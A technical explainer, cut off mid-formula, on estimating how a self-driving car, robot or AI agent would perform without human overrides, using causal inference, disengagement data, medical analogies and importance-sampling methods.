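# Estimating what a human or AI controller would have achieved without being overridden

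## What it means to ask what a controller would have achieved unaided

In many tasks, a human and an AI system share control, with one doing the work while the other watches and can take over. When a self-driving car is tested, for example, software steers while a trained person sits in the driver's seat, ready to grab the wheel. If the car completes a thousand trips without a crash, the software and the driver achieved that result together. To decide whether the car can go out with an empty driver's seat, we need to know what share of those trips the software would have completed by itself, which nobody has observed. Estimating that share is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under some other course of action.

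Test drivers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, sometimes switch off the automation and brake or steer to avoid a possible collision. The outcome may then differ from what would have happened with nobody in the seat, as Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. Their data from the Phoenix area cover 6.1 million miles with a driver on board and only 65,000 without one. For the takeovers, they simulated the next few seconds with the software still in charge. They counted 47 contacts between a Waymo car and something else, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred only in simulation. A count of real contacts alone would have left out more than half of the total.

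Regulators also need to know how a car would have performed without its safety driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing autonomous vehicles. Under the rules in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it moves on to driverless testing. According to the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the application for a driverless permit must list the system failures, collisions and braking events from that earlier driving, all of which took place with a person ready to step in.

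Counting takeovers does not help much, because a nervous driver in a good car can take over more often than a relaxed driver in a bad one. California used to require such counts. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered detected failures as well as takeovers that "the safe operation of the vehicle requires". To apply the second part of that definition, the driver has to guess what the car would have done. The DMV has now dropped the requirement because, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The old definition appears too narrow to cover all of those takeovers, which suggests it was hard to apply.

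The unaided performance being estimated can also be a human's. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, studied chess players whose moves an AI assistant may replace on a limited share of turns. To choose well when to intervene, the assistant needs an estimate of how the game would go if the player carried on alone. The researchers could train a model on 256 million positions from the chess website Lichess, where people had played their own moves to the end of the game. Waymo, by contrast, had about one driverless mile for every hundred supervised ones. The estimate is harder to make the less the original controller has worked alone on comparable tasks.

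### Terms and notation

The original controller is the human or AI policy whose unaided performance is in question. The overriding controller can take over from it, and is called an operator if human. A run is one attempt at the task, such as a trip or a game, and has steps $t = 1, \dots, T$. The history $H_t$ is everything on record just before step $t$ takes effect: the task, the observations, the earlier actions and overrides and, if logged, the action the original controller proposes for step $t$.

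Let $\pi$ be the original controller's policy, meaning how it chooses actions given the history $h$ of what has happened so far, and let $\mu$ be the overriding controller's policy. Let $A_t = 1$ if the overriding controller's action replaces the original controller's at step $t$, and $A_t = 0$ otherwise. The override rule $g(h)$ is the probability that $A_t = 1$ given $h$.

Narayanan and colleagues combine their two policies in the same way, except that their override rule depends only on the current board position. That is reasonable for software they designed themselves, but it looks wrong for human operators. *Q-OIL* (2026), a paper on how machines can learn from human takeovers, reports that the value of the action the machine was about to take, relative to the best available action, was nearly the same whether or not people took over. Recent progress did differ, with takeovers following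 stretches in which it had stalled or gone backwards. So $g$ has to depend on the history, and a log that records only the moment of takeover omits much of the operator's reason for taking over.

The outcome $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, though it could be any score. Alongside it stands a potential outcome, $Y(0)$, which is the outcome the run would have had with no override at any step. The two quantities that matter most are averages over runs:

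$$V_0 = \mathbb{E}[Y(0)] \quad \text{(unaided value)}, \qquad V_g = \mathbb{E}[Y] \quad \text{(assisted value)}.$$

The unaided value is what the controller would have achieved with no override at any step. If the test driver takes over in the fourth minute of a trip, it is easy to ask only how the trip would have gone without that takeover, which leaves open whether the driver could still have stepped in during the fifth. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, distinguish these cases for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks through a series of tool calls that a reviewer may check. They define the effect of one intervention when later interventions continue at random, the effect of one intervention when no more follow, and the gain from a whole policy of intervening over never intervening. Adding up the effects of single interventions does not in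 general give the gain from the policy, because each intervention changes which situations arise later and how many chances to intervene there are.

### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the example is far simpler than real runs. Of 1,000 runs, half are easy and half are hard. Unaided, the original controller would succeed in 95% of the easy runs and 30% of the hard ones. At the start of each run, the operator sees which kind it is and either takes over for the whole run or leaves it alone. The operator takes over 10% of the easy runs and 80% of the hard ones, chosen at random within each kind, and succeeds in 90% of each group. The counts below are expected values, so some end in a half.

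| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Successes if the original controller ran everything | 475 | 150 | 625 |
| Runs the operator takes | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Successes in runs the operator takes | 45 | 360 | 405 |
| Successes in runs left alone | 427.5 | 30 | 457.5 |
| Successes with overrides in place | 472.5 | 390 | 862.5 |

The unaided value is 0.625 and the assisted value is 0.8625. The whole gain comes from the hard runs, where the overrides add 240 successes. On the easy runs, the operator does slightly worse than the original controller would have, so the 50 overrides there reduce the number of successes by 2.5.

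An evaluator can read 0.8625 directly from the log, but not 0.625, because the log doesn't show how the original controller would have done in the 450 runs that the operator took. It would have succeeded in 167.5 of them (47.5 easy and 120 hard), and adding these to the 457.5 successes in the runs left alone gives 625. To estimate the unaided value, the evaluator has to find a substitute for the unobserved 167.5.

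### Three questions that people confuse

The unaided value is an average over many runs. In reinforcement learning, the field that studies how to learn policies from trial and error, estimating this average is called off-policy evaluation. *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) describes it as estimating the performance of one policy from runs that a different policy produced. Here the mixture of $\pi$ and $\mu$ produced the runs, and the policy under evaluation is $\pi$ alone. A permit decision depends on this average. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes such a use, in which Waymo drives with an operator, simulates only the moments at which the operator took control, and compares the estimated collision rate with benchmarks for human drivers.

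Whether one particular run would have succeeded unaided is a separate question from how often such runs succeed. The original controller succeeds in 30% of hard runs, but a hard run in which the operator took over and succeeded had its own traffic and chance events, and the original controller either would have succeeded in it or would not. Parbhoo and colleagues draw the same distinction in medicine, between whether new patients will do better on another drug and whether a patient who died would have survived on it. The second question requires holding fixed everything peculiar to that patient's case, so they use structural causal models, which specify how each event follows from its causes and from chance.

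*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a braking example that closely fits the test car. Whether braking hard will avoid an accident is a question about the effect of an action, and repeated trials can answer it. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is about a moment that is already over, and on a real road nobody can rerun it with the brake released. The paper places this second question on a higher level than the first in a hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

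The same simulation can be used to answer both questions, which is one reason people confuse them. Schwall and colleagues use simulated continuations individually to find faults in the software, and in aggregate to measure on-road performance. But some errors matter for one use and not the other. If a simulator wrongly predicts contact after ten takeovers and wrongly predicts no contact after ten others, the total number of predicted contacts is still right, but twenty individual predictions are wrong.

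Answers to the other two questions do not settle how to divide responsibility for the outcome between the controllers. Suppose the test driver swerves round a cyclist and clips a parked van, and a perfect simulation shows that the software would have hit the cyclist. The override improved the outcome, but the driver's swerve damaged the van, and the software had brought the car too close to the cyclist. Dividing responsibility requires a rule for weighing these contributions. One such rule, the degree of responsibility, gives each agent a number from 0 to 1. The number is lower when more other things must change before that agent's action makes a difference.

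Sawarni and colleagues suggest that when an agent fails, their estimate of the effect of intervening at a given decision can indicate whether that decision contributed much to the failure. This helps in deciding which kinds of decision to review. However, the estimate is an average over comparable histories, so it supports a claim such as "unreviewed order cancellations tend to go wrong" much better than a claim that a particular cancellation caused a particular run to fail.

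### What has to hold before the logs can answer

Estimates of the unaided value from logged runs depend on three conditions. Sawarni and colleagues state all three under slightly different names and add a fourth, that one run must not affect another.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a run is the outcome that corresponds to the overrides that took place. If no override occurred, then $Y = Y(0)$, meaning the run went as it would have with no operator present. This can fail when the controller behaves differently because it expects to be overridden. For example, a chess player who expects the assistant to catch blunders may play carelessly even in games where it never steps in.

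Overlap means that every situation the original controller would reach alone is sometimes left without an override, so $g(h) < 1$ for every such history $h$. The example meets this condition because the operator leaves 100 of the 500 hard runs alone. If the operator took over every hard run, the log would contain no case of the original controller finishing one, and no amount of further data of the same kind would reveal the 30%. Even when the condition holds, long runs without an override can be rare. Sawarni and colleagues decide each intervention in their experiments by a fair coin flip, and at that rate only about one in a thousand runs with ten possible intervention points would have no intervention.

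Sequential ignorability, which Sawarni and colleagues call sequential exchangeability, is the assumption that, given the recorded history, each decision to override is independent of how the run would have gone under the original controller. Deciding overrides by coin flip guarantees this, but human judgement does not. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) describes the assumption as "almost always violated" in observational data when the rule behind the decisions is unknown, and a test driver's rule for intervening is mostly unrecorded.

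In the example, the condition holds only if the log records difficulty. The operator picks at random among hard runs, so the 100 hard runs left alone can then be used to estimate how the original controller would have done on the 400 taken over. If the log does not record difficulty, an override is a sign that the run was hard. The runs left alone are then mostly easy, which makes the original controller look better than it is.

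## How the timing of overrides biases the estimate

Operators usually take over because a run looks likely to go badly, so the original controller's success rate in the remaining runs overstates how well it would do across all runs. In the constructed example, it succeeds in 83% of the runs left alone, but would succeed in only 62.5% if it controlled every run. The bias grows when operators are better at spotting hard runs. If the operator takes over 95% of the hard runs instead of 80%, the original controller's success rate in the remaining runs rises to 92%, although the controller hasn't changed.

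*Q-OIL* found that takeovers follow stalled or falling progress, which fits this pattern. In its pilot study, eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three manipulation tasks, over 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers measured progress by training a separate reference policy and estimating that policy's prospects of success from each situation. They then turned the finding into an override rule for simulated operators, who take over with a high probability if the prospects have improved by less than a set amount over a fixed number of recent steps, and with a low probability otherwise. These simulated operators ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did. The study is small, and operators may treat a finished product differently from a robot in training. But if the rule is even roughly right, people decide whether to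 override by looking at recent progress, which also predicts the outcome.

In a causal diagram of this problem, arrows run from causes to their effects. One arrow runs from the override to the outcome, because the operator's actions change what happens. Two more start at the sign of trouble. One leads to the override, because the operator reacts to the sign, and the other leads to the outcome, because trouble makes failure more likely whoever is in control. Overrides and outcomes would therefore be correlated even if overrides had no effect on outcomes.

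The evaluator can correct the estimate in the example by giving more weight to the hard runs that weren't overridden, but only if the log records the sign of trouble. Fitting a model of the override rule to the log doesn't help when the sign is hidden. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* simulates autism treatment with decisions that depend on a hidden factor, and notes that the rule estimated from the recorded data then differs from the true one.

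### Three ways to score the runs the operator took

Let $q$ be the share of runs that the operator takes, and $s$ the original controller's success rate in the runs left alone. Let $r$ be the share of the operator's runs in which the original controller would have succeeded. Then

$$V_0 = (1-q)\,s + q\,r.$$

In the example, an evaluator can compute $q = 0.45$ and $s = 0.832$ from the log, but not $r$, which is $167.5/450 = 0.372$. The evaluator can drop the operator's runs, count them as successes or count them as failures, and each choice amounts to a guess at $r$. A guess of $\hat r$ gives an error of $q(\hat r - r)$ in the estimate. An evaluator who counts the runs as successes can credit the original controller with only the operator's actual successes or with every run the operator took.

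| What the evaluator does with the 450 runs | Guess at $r$ | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 0.832 | 0.832 | +0.207 |
| Credits the operator's actual successes | 0.900 | 0.8625 | +0.2375 |
| Counts all of them as successes | 1 | 0.9075 | +0.2825 |
| Counts all of them as failures | 0 | 0.4575 | −0.1675 |

Dropping the overridden runs gives an estimate of $457.5/550 = 0.832$. This would be correct if overrides had nothing to do with how the run would otherwise go, for instance if the operator took over whenever a coin landed heads. Medical statisticians do something similar in a per-protocol analysis, which keeps only the patients who stuck to their assigned treatment. According to *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, some trials, especially in cancer, let patients switch treatment after their disease has progressed.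 The patients who never switch are then disproportionately those who were doing well.

Crediting the original controller with the operator's actual successes gives the assisted value, 0.8625. The operator succeeded in 405 of the 450 runs, but the original controller would have succeeded in only 167.5 of them, so it gets credit for 237.5 successes it would not have achieved. The estimate is correct only if the two would do equally well on these runs. It can also be too low, since operators don't always improve matters. The corrections in *Q-OIL* did not consistently raise the robot's prospects, and they were worse than people's demonstrations of the same tasks.

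Counting all 450 runs as successes is correct if every override was needless. Waymo's data come close to this. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact after more than 99.9% of disengagements, which in their paper include every time the automation was switched off, for any reason. The 29 simulated contacts must have come from more than 29,000 disengagements, yet they were more than half of the contacts counted. When failures are this rare, an evaluator who assumes that every override was needless can be right about nearly all of them and still miss most of the failures.

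Counting all 450 overridden runs as failures gives an estimate of 0.4575, which is correct if the original controller would have failed every one of them. If an operator could foresee the outcomes and took over exactly the 375 runs that the original controller was going to fail, the log would show 625 unaided successes in 1,000 runs, and this method would give the correct estimate of 0.625. Dropping the overridden runs from the same log would give an estimate of 1.

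Real overrides vary in what they prevent. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, drove a research vehicle with open-source software for 236 km around Munich and sorted its 30 disengagements by what would probably have happened without them. In some, a collision or other serious hazard was likely. In others, the software was behaving incorrectly but would probably have recovered, was about to break a traffic rule without endangering anyone, or had stopped safely and could not continue. In six, the safety driver did not need to act. Excluding every ride with an override would have left only six of the 26 rides.

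The right score for some of these events also depends on what counts as success. Six of the disengagements happened because vehicles were standing in the lane and the software could not determine whether to go round them. A car left stuck behind them would have failed if success means reaching the destination, but succeeded if it means avoiding a collision.

Drug trials have the same difficulty with rescue therapy, the extra treatment doctors give a patient who is getting worse. International guidelines set out five strategies for such events, and *Handling rescue therapy in myasthenia gravis clinical trials* applies them to trials for that muscle-weakening disease. A "treatment policy" strategy uses each patient's outcome whether or not they received rescue, which corresponds to the assisted value. Under a "hypothetical" strategy, the analyst estimates what would have happened if nobody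 had received rescue, which corresponds to the unaided value. Under a "composite" strategy, as *The estimands framework* explains, rescue becomes part of the outcome, and patients who receive it get a set value, such as failure.

*The estimands framework* also notes that a treatment policy strategy suits events that would occur in routine practice as well as in the study. So 0.8625 is the right figure for a company that plans to keep an operator in every car, but the wrong one if the company plans to remove the operator.

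### What changes when overrides happen mid-run

In the constructed example, the operator decides once, at the start. In most real tasks, the operator can step in at any moment, and the original controller's earlier actions help create the situation that prompts the override.

A second invented example shows the effect on the estimate. A robot working alone gets into trouble halfway through 40% of its runs. It succeeds in 25% of those runs and 95% of the others, so its unaided value is $0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.67$. Suppose an operator flips a coin before each run and, on heads, guides the robot through the first half. Trouble arises in only 10% of the guided runs. The robot does the second half of every run alone, with the same success rates as before. Over the whole log, trouble arises in 25% of runs.

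If an evaluator knows the robot's exact success rates with and without trouble, and weights them by how often each situation appears in the log, the estimate is $0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.95 = 0.775$. This is too high because the operator's early guidance made trouble rarer, and the evaluator credits the robot for that. The evaluator needs to know both how well the original controller copes with each situation and how often it would get into each one by itself.

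Epidemiologists call the general problem time-varying confounding. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* illustrates it with HIV. Before 2016, doctors started antiretroviral therapy once a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, dropped below a threshold. The therapy then raised the count, and the new count affected later treatment decisions.

The usual way to adjust for a confounder is to compare cases in which it has the same value. But in *Using generalized linear models to implement g-estimation for survival data*, Seaman, Keogh and colleagues (2021) warn that standard regression adjustment can remove part of the effect under study and introduce bias. In the robot example, early guidance raises the success rate from 67% to 88%. If the evaluator compares only runs with the same amount of trouble, guidance seems to do nothing, because it helps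 only by preventing trouble. If the operator also tends to step in when trouble arises, the evaluator can't ignore trouble either, because it affects both the later overrides and the outcome.

Short runs are more likely to finish without an override because the operator has less time to intervene. Seegert and colleagues recorded 0.127 disengagements per kilometre. If overrides came at that rate regardless of what was happening, a 10 km trip would have a 28% chance of finishing without one, and a 20 km trip about 8%. With equal numbers of each, nearly four-fifths of the trips without an override would be 10 km trips. If long trips are also harder, dropping the trips with overrides makes the original controller look too good, even when the overrides are unrelated to what happens on the trip. When the length is known in advance, the evaluator can compare trips of equal length. This helps less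 when the length depends on the driving, as it does when a car stays stuck until someone takes over.

Run length can also make the original controller look worse. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* describes the equivalent problem in cancer research. Patients must survive until their treatment starts, so those who die while waiting for it are counted as untreated and inflate that group's death rate. Similarly, a robot that drops its load in the first second, before anyone can react, counts as an unaided failure, while a run that the operator takes over after ten minutes must have lasted that long without failing. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* traces such errors to selecting or grouping cases using information that emerges only after the start, such as whether a run was overridden. Overriding bad runs makes the controller look better,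 and early failures offset some of that bias, by an amount that depends on how quickly the operator can react.

A careful operator may act before anything has gone visibly wrong. In five of the six needless interventions in Munich, the car was approaching an object it had already detected, but the driver probably doubted that it had. An expert annotator could see from the recordings that the software was coping, but the driver could not see this at the time. Drivers may also notice things that the recordings miss, such as a child about to step out from behind a van. Seegert and colleagues accept that their recordings leave out such cues, and suggest debriefing drivers or having them make short notes at the time. Without these accounts, a log can show an ordinary stretch of road just before an override that the driver had good reason to make. An evaluator who matches that stretch with other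 ordinary ones will then overestimate how well the software would have done.

An override can prevent the very events that would have shown whether it was needed. If an operator brakes before the software does, nobody finds out whether the software would have braked. The override also changes what other people do. Schwall and colleagues imagine a Waymo car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and maintains speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. The log records how that driver responded to the operator, but the evaluator needs to know how the driver would have responded if the Waymo car had kept slowing down.

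**Situations that are always overridden.** Three of the Munich disengagements happened because the software misread a red light as green or off. A responsible safety driver intervenes every time this happens, so no amount of supervised driving will show how often the car would have hit something at the junction. Overlap fails here, and recording the operator's reasons doesn't restore it. If the operator in the first constructed example took over every hard run, the unaided value could be anything from 0.475 to 0.975, even if each run's difficulty were recorded.

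### Confounding by indication in medicine

Doctors also tend to intervene when they expect things to go badly. The reason for giving a treatment is called its indication, and confounding by indication occurs when that reason also affects how the patient fares. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for research on the effects of medicines, notes that some have called this bias "intractable". The degree of confounding is hard to assess because it depends on a professional's prognosis for an individual patient, which may never be recorded. A safety driver's sense that the car is about to make a mistake is similarly hard to recover because it may not be recorded either.

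Spironolactone, a heart failure drug, shows how badly this can mislead. *Initiation of eplerenone vs. spironolactone and all-cause mortality in HFrEF* reports that it cut deaths by 30% in the randomised trial RALES. *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* describes an attempt to reproduce that result from ordinary patient data by propensity score matching, which pairs treated and untreated patients whose records suggest they were similarly likely to be treated. In the matched groups, spironolactone appeared to increase the risk of death substantially.

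Just over 80% of patients on spironolactone survived the first year in both the trial and the matched study. The reversal must therefore have come mainly from the untreated patients, who did much better in the matched study than in the trial. This was probably because doctors had left the healthier patients untreated and the records did not capture that difference in health. Other differences between the trial and ordinary practice may have contributed, since the trial's patients were much younger than those in observational data.

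The same thing happens to the operator in the first constructed example. The operator succeeds in 90% of the runs taken over, and the original controller succeeds in 83% of the runs left alone, so overrides seem to add 7 percentage points. But the original controller would have succeeded in only 37% of the runs taken over, so the overrides actually added 53 points there. An operator who succeeded in 80% of those runs would appear to do harm while more than doubling the number of successes. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated intensive care studies to see how often this bias would lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a treatment was useless or harmful when doctors gave it to sicker patients.

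Drug researchers can sometimes reduce the problem by comparing two drugs for the same condition, since doctors had similar reasons to treat both groups. The study of eplerenone and spironolactone did this and found 17% lower mortality with eplerenone. The equivalent for shared control would be to compare two operators who step in for the same reasons. That could show which operator is better at rescuing runs, but it would not help estimate the unaided value.

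### Why override rates do not measure quality

It is tempting to skip all this and judge a controller by how often people override it. Let $F$ be the share of runs that the original controller would fail unaided, $a$ the share of those runs that the operator takes over, and $b$ the share of the other runs that the operator takes over. The override rate is then

$$q = F a + (1 - F)\,b.$$

In the first constructed example, $F = 0.375$, $a = 0.753$ and $b = 0.268$, which gives an override rate of 0.45. That rate alone isn't enough to work out $F$, because $a$ and $b$, which describe the operator, are also unknown. If the original controller improved so that it succeeded in 60% of hard runs instead of 30%, its unaided value would rise from 0.625 to 0.775, but an operator who goes by difficulty would still take over 45% of runs. If the operator became nervous and took over 30% of the easy runs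 instead of 10%, the rate would rise to 55% with no change in the controller.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, model this dependence on the operator mathematically. In the simplest version, the operator takes over when the expected benefit of human control is at least $h/p$, where $h$ is the cost of switching and $p$ is the operator's propensity to override. Halving $p$ doubles the benefit needed to prompt a takeover, so a tired or trusting operator, whose $p$ is lower, takes over later than an alert one. Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet calibrated $p$ against real operators, so we can't use the model to estimate how large these differences are in practice.

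According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), human drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements in California's 2022 and 2023 reports, some out of "an abundance of caution". Testers gave distinct descriptions of what had happened in only 4% of reports. The law firm Fenwick's article *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020) gives the example of Toyota Research Institute, which described nearly all of its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", a phrase that doesn't show whether the car was about to hit someone.

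The rate also depends on where a company drives. As Fenwick points out, a company can improve its figures by testing on easy roads, and can look bad because it tries out new software in California while running a reliable service in another state. A company can also lower its rate by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes testing more dangerous. The companies that complained about the metric had an interest in getting rid of it, but they were right on this point. The California DMV's announcement of the latest figures, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

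A falling intervention rate is some evidence that the car is improving if the drivers, their instructions and the routes all stay the same. Even then, drivers who see the car improve may trust it more and intervene less, so the rate can fall faster than the car improves.

California has replaced disengagement reports with measures that avoid some of these problems, listed in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must now report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it. Since no safety driver was on board to step in earlier, this is close to a direct observation of unaided performance. During testing, companies must also report hard braking in autonomous mode on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard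 if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Nobody has to judge whether the braking was necessary, but the measure still depends on when the safety driver takes over. If the driver takes over and brakes first, the car is no longer in autonomous mode and there is no braking event to report.

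## Reweighting logged runs to estimate unaided performance

In the first constructed example, the operator left 100 of the 500 hard runs alone, and the original controller succeeded in 30 of them. Since the operator chose at random among hard runs, those 100 are a fair sample of all 500, and an evaluator can count each of them five times. The operator left 450 of the 500 easy runs alone, so each of those counts 1.11 times. The estimate of the unaided value is then

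$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{427.5}{0.9} + \frac{30}{0.2}\right) = \frac{475 + 150}{1000} = 0.625,$$

which is correct. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the operator's 450 runs turned out, only how likely the operator was to leave each kind of run alone. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

### Deriving the weights

The same idea works when the operator can step in at any moment. Take one particular course that a run could follow over $T$ steps with no override, and let $c$ be the probability of that course when the original controller works alone. This $c$ is the product of the chance of the starting situation, the chances that the controller picks each action, and the chances that the surroundings respond as they do. With an operator present, all of these things still have to happen, and the operator also has to hold back at every step. The operator holds back at step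 $t$ with probability $1 - g(h_t)$, so the probability of the same course is now

$$c \times \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - g(h_t)\bigr).$$

The weight of a run is its unaided probability divided by its probability with the operator present. The $c$ cancels, which leaves

$$W = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - g(H_t)\bigr)} & \text{if the run has no override,} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if it has one or more,} \end{cases} \qquad V_0 = \mathbb{E}[W\,Y].$$

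Runs with an override get zero weight because the original controller could not have produced them alone. To estimate $V_0$, the evaluator multiplies each run's outcome by its weight and averages over all the runs in the log.

Because $c$ cancels, the evaluator doesn't have to model the traffic or know how the original controller chooses its actions, which helps a lot when that controller is a person. But the cancellation relies on sequential ignorability. If the operator refrains from overriding partly because of something unrecorded that predicts a good outcome, the runs without overrides will go better than expected from their recorded histories, and $c$ will differ between the two cases. Overlap is also necessary, because without it some weights would require dividing by zero.

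*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* gives the general formula, in which each step contributes the probability that the evaluated policy takes the logged action, divided by the probability that the logging policy takes it. Jiang and Xie (2025) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the resulting estimate is unbiased (correct on average over all the logs that could have arisen) if the logging policy has some chance of taking every action the evaluated policy might take.

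Reweighting also works for the robot example, in which the operator flips a coin and, on heads, guides the robot through the first half of the run. Suppose the operator also takes over the second half of 60% of the runs in which trouble arises. Of 1,000 runs, 500 are unguided in the first half. Of these, 300 have no trouble, and the robot succeeds in 285. The other 200 run into trouble. The operator leaves 80 of them alone, and the robot completes 20. A run without trouble had a 0.5 chance of no override, so its weight is 2. A run with trouble had a $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ chance, so its weight is 5. The weighted successes are $285 \times 2 + 20 \times 5 = 670$, and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives the correct unaided value of 0.67.

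Reweighting avoids the problem with comparing runs that had the same amount of trouble, because it uses trouble only to estimate how likely an override was. It also corrects for run length. If a robot drops its load in the first second, the operator has few chances to step in, so that run gets a weight close to 1. A long run that finishes without an override gets a large weight because it represents many others that the operator interrupted.

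### What long runs cost

Suppose the log holds 10,000 runs of 100 steps each, and the chance of an override is the same at every step, whatever is happening. Even a small chance per step then leaves few override-free runs to reweight.

| Chance of an override per step | Share of runs without one | Runs left out of 10,000 | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 3,660 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 13.3% | 1,326 | 7.5 |
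| 5% | 0.6% | 59 | 169 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.3 | 37,649 |

At 5%, the evaluator has about 59 usable runs, each with a weight near 169. If the unaided value is 0.625, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.10, so it could easily come out at 0.5 or 0.75. The estimate is unbiased because the overrides don't depend on how the run is going. But the evaluator has lost almost all of the data, and could have learned as much from about 59 runs with no operator present.

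Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. Their bound on the error grows with $\sqrt{C^T/n}$, where $n$ is the number of runs and $C$ is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities at any one step. In the 5% case, $C = 1/0.95$ and $C^{100}$ is 169. They note that the problem goes away if $C$ gets proportionally closer to 1 as runs get longer. In shared control, this means that the problem depends on how often the operator steps in per run, not on how finely the log divides time into steps. An operator who steps in five times in a typical run leaves very little data to reweight.

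The evaluator can sometimes keep a few overridden runs in which the operator did exactly what the original controller was about to do. If the log records both the action the controller proposed and the action that took effect, the evaluator can find these steps and treat them as if no override had occurred, as long as the weights use the probability that the two actions match. This might help with chess moves or button presses, but a driver's steering will almost never match the software's exactly.

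When weights are unequal, the number of usable runs overstates how much they reveal, since a handful of heavily weighted runs can decide the answer. The usual correction is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

In the first constructed example, 550 runs have no override, but their effective sample size is about 327 because the 100 hard ones are weighted so heavily. The reduction can be far larger in real data. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), an evaluation of computer-generated treatment policies for stroke patients, found an effective sample size of 93.6 among 44,894 patients in one of its analyses. The largest weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$.

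The stroke study cites a rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the actual one. The effective number seems to matter more than the percentage. In a log of a million 100-step runs with a 5% chance of an override at each step, only 0.6% of the runs would remain, but that is more than 5,900, which is plenty for estimating an ordinary success rate, though not for estimating how often a self-driving car crashes.

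### Getting more from the same weights

Dividing by the number of runs can produce an estimated success rate above 1, which is impossible. In the 5% case, suppose that 70 runs avoid an override instead of 59, and that 60 of them succeed. The estimate is then $60 \times 169 / 10{,}000$, or 1.01. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead gives $60/70 = 0.86$. These self-normalised weights introduce some bias, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), but it disappears as the log grows, and the estimate usually varies less. In the 5% case, the standard error falls from about 0.10 to about 0.06. Self-normalising doesn't help when only one run avoided an override, because the estimate is then 0 or 1, depending on whether that run succeeded.

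Per-decision weights help when the outcome builds up over the run, as when a robot delivers parcels one after another. Whether the operator steps in at step 50 can't affect a parcel delivered at step 20, so the evaluator can weight that delivery using the first 20 steps alone:

$$\hat V_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} W_{i,t}\,R_{i,t},$$

where $R_{i,t}$ is what run $i$ gains at step $t$ and $W_{i,t}$ is the weight calculated up to and including that step. At 5% per step, about 3,585 of the 10,000 runs are still free of overrides after 20 steps, each with a weight of 2.8. A run that the operator takes over at step 50 now contributes its first 49 steps instead of nothing. Crashes can be counted in the same way, but per-decision weights do nothing for a game of chess, where the whole outcome arrives at the end.

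Some evaluators also clip the weights, replacing any above a limit with the limit. This makes the estimate steadier, but it reduces the weight of the runs that the operator was most likely to take over, which are often the hardest. If the evaluator in the first constructed example clips the weights at 3 and self-normalises, the estimate rises from 0.625 to 0.71, closer to the 0.83 that comes from dropping the overridden runs.

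### Learning from runs that had overrides

Importance sampling discards everything after an override, even though the original controller may have made most of the decisions in the run. Fitted Q-evaluation can use that data. It fits a function $\hat q(s, a)$ that estimates the expected outcome if action $a$ occurs in situation $s$ and the original controller makes every later decision.

The input is a list of logged steps, each consisting of a situation, the action taken, any gain $r$ and the next situation $s'$. The evaluator also needs to be able to work out what the original controller would do in each next situation. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, describe the procedure as a series of ordinary prediction problems. Starting from an arbitrary guess, each round fits a new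 $\hat q(s, a)$ to the target

$$r + \hat q_{\text{previous}}\bigl(s', \pi(s')\bigr),$$

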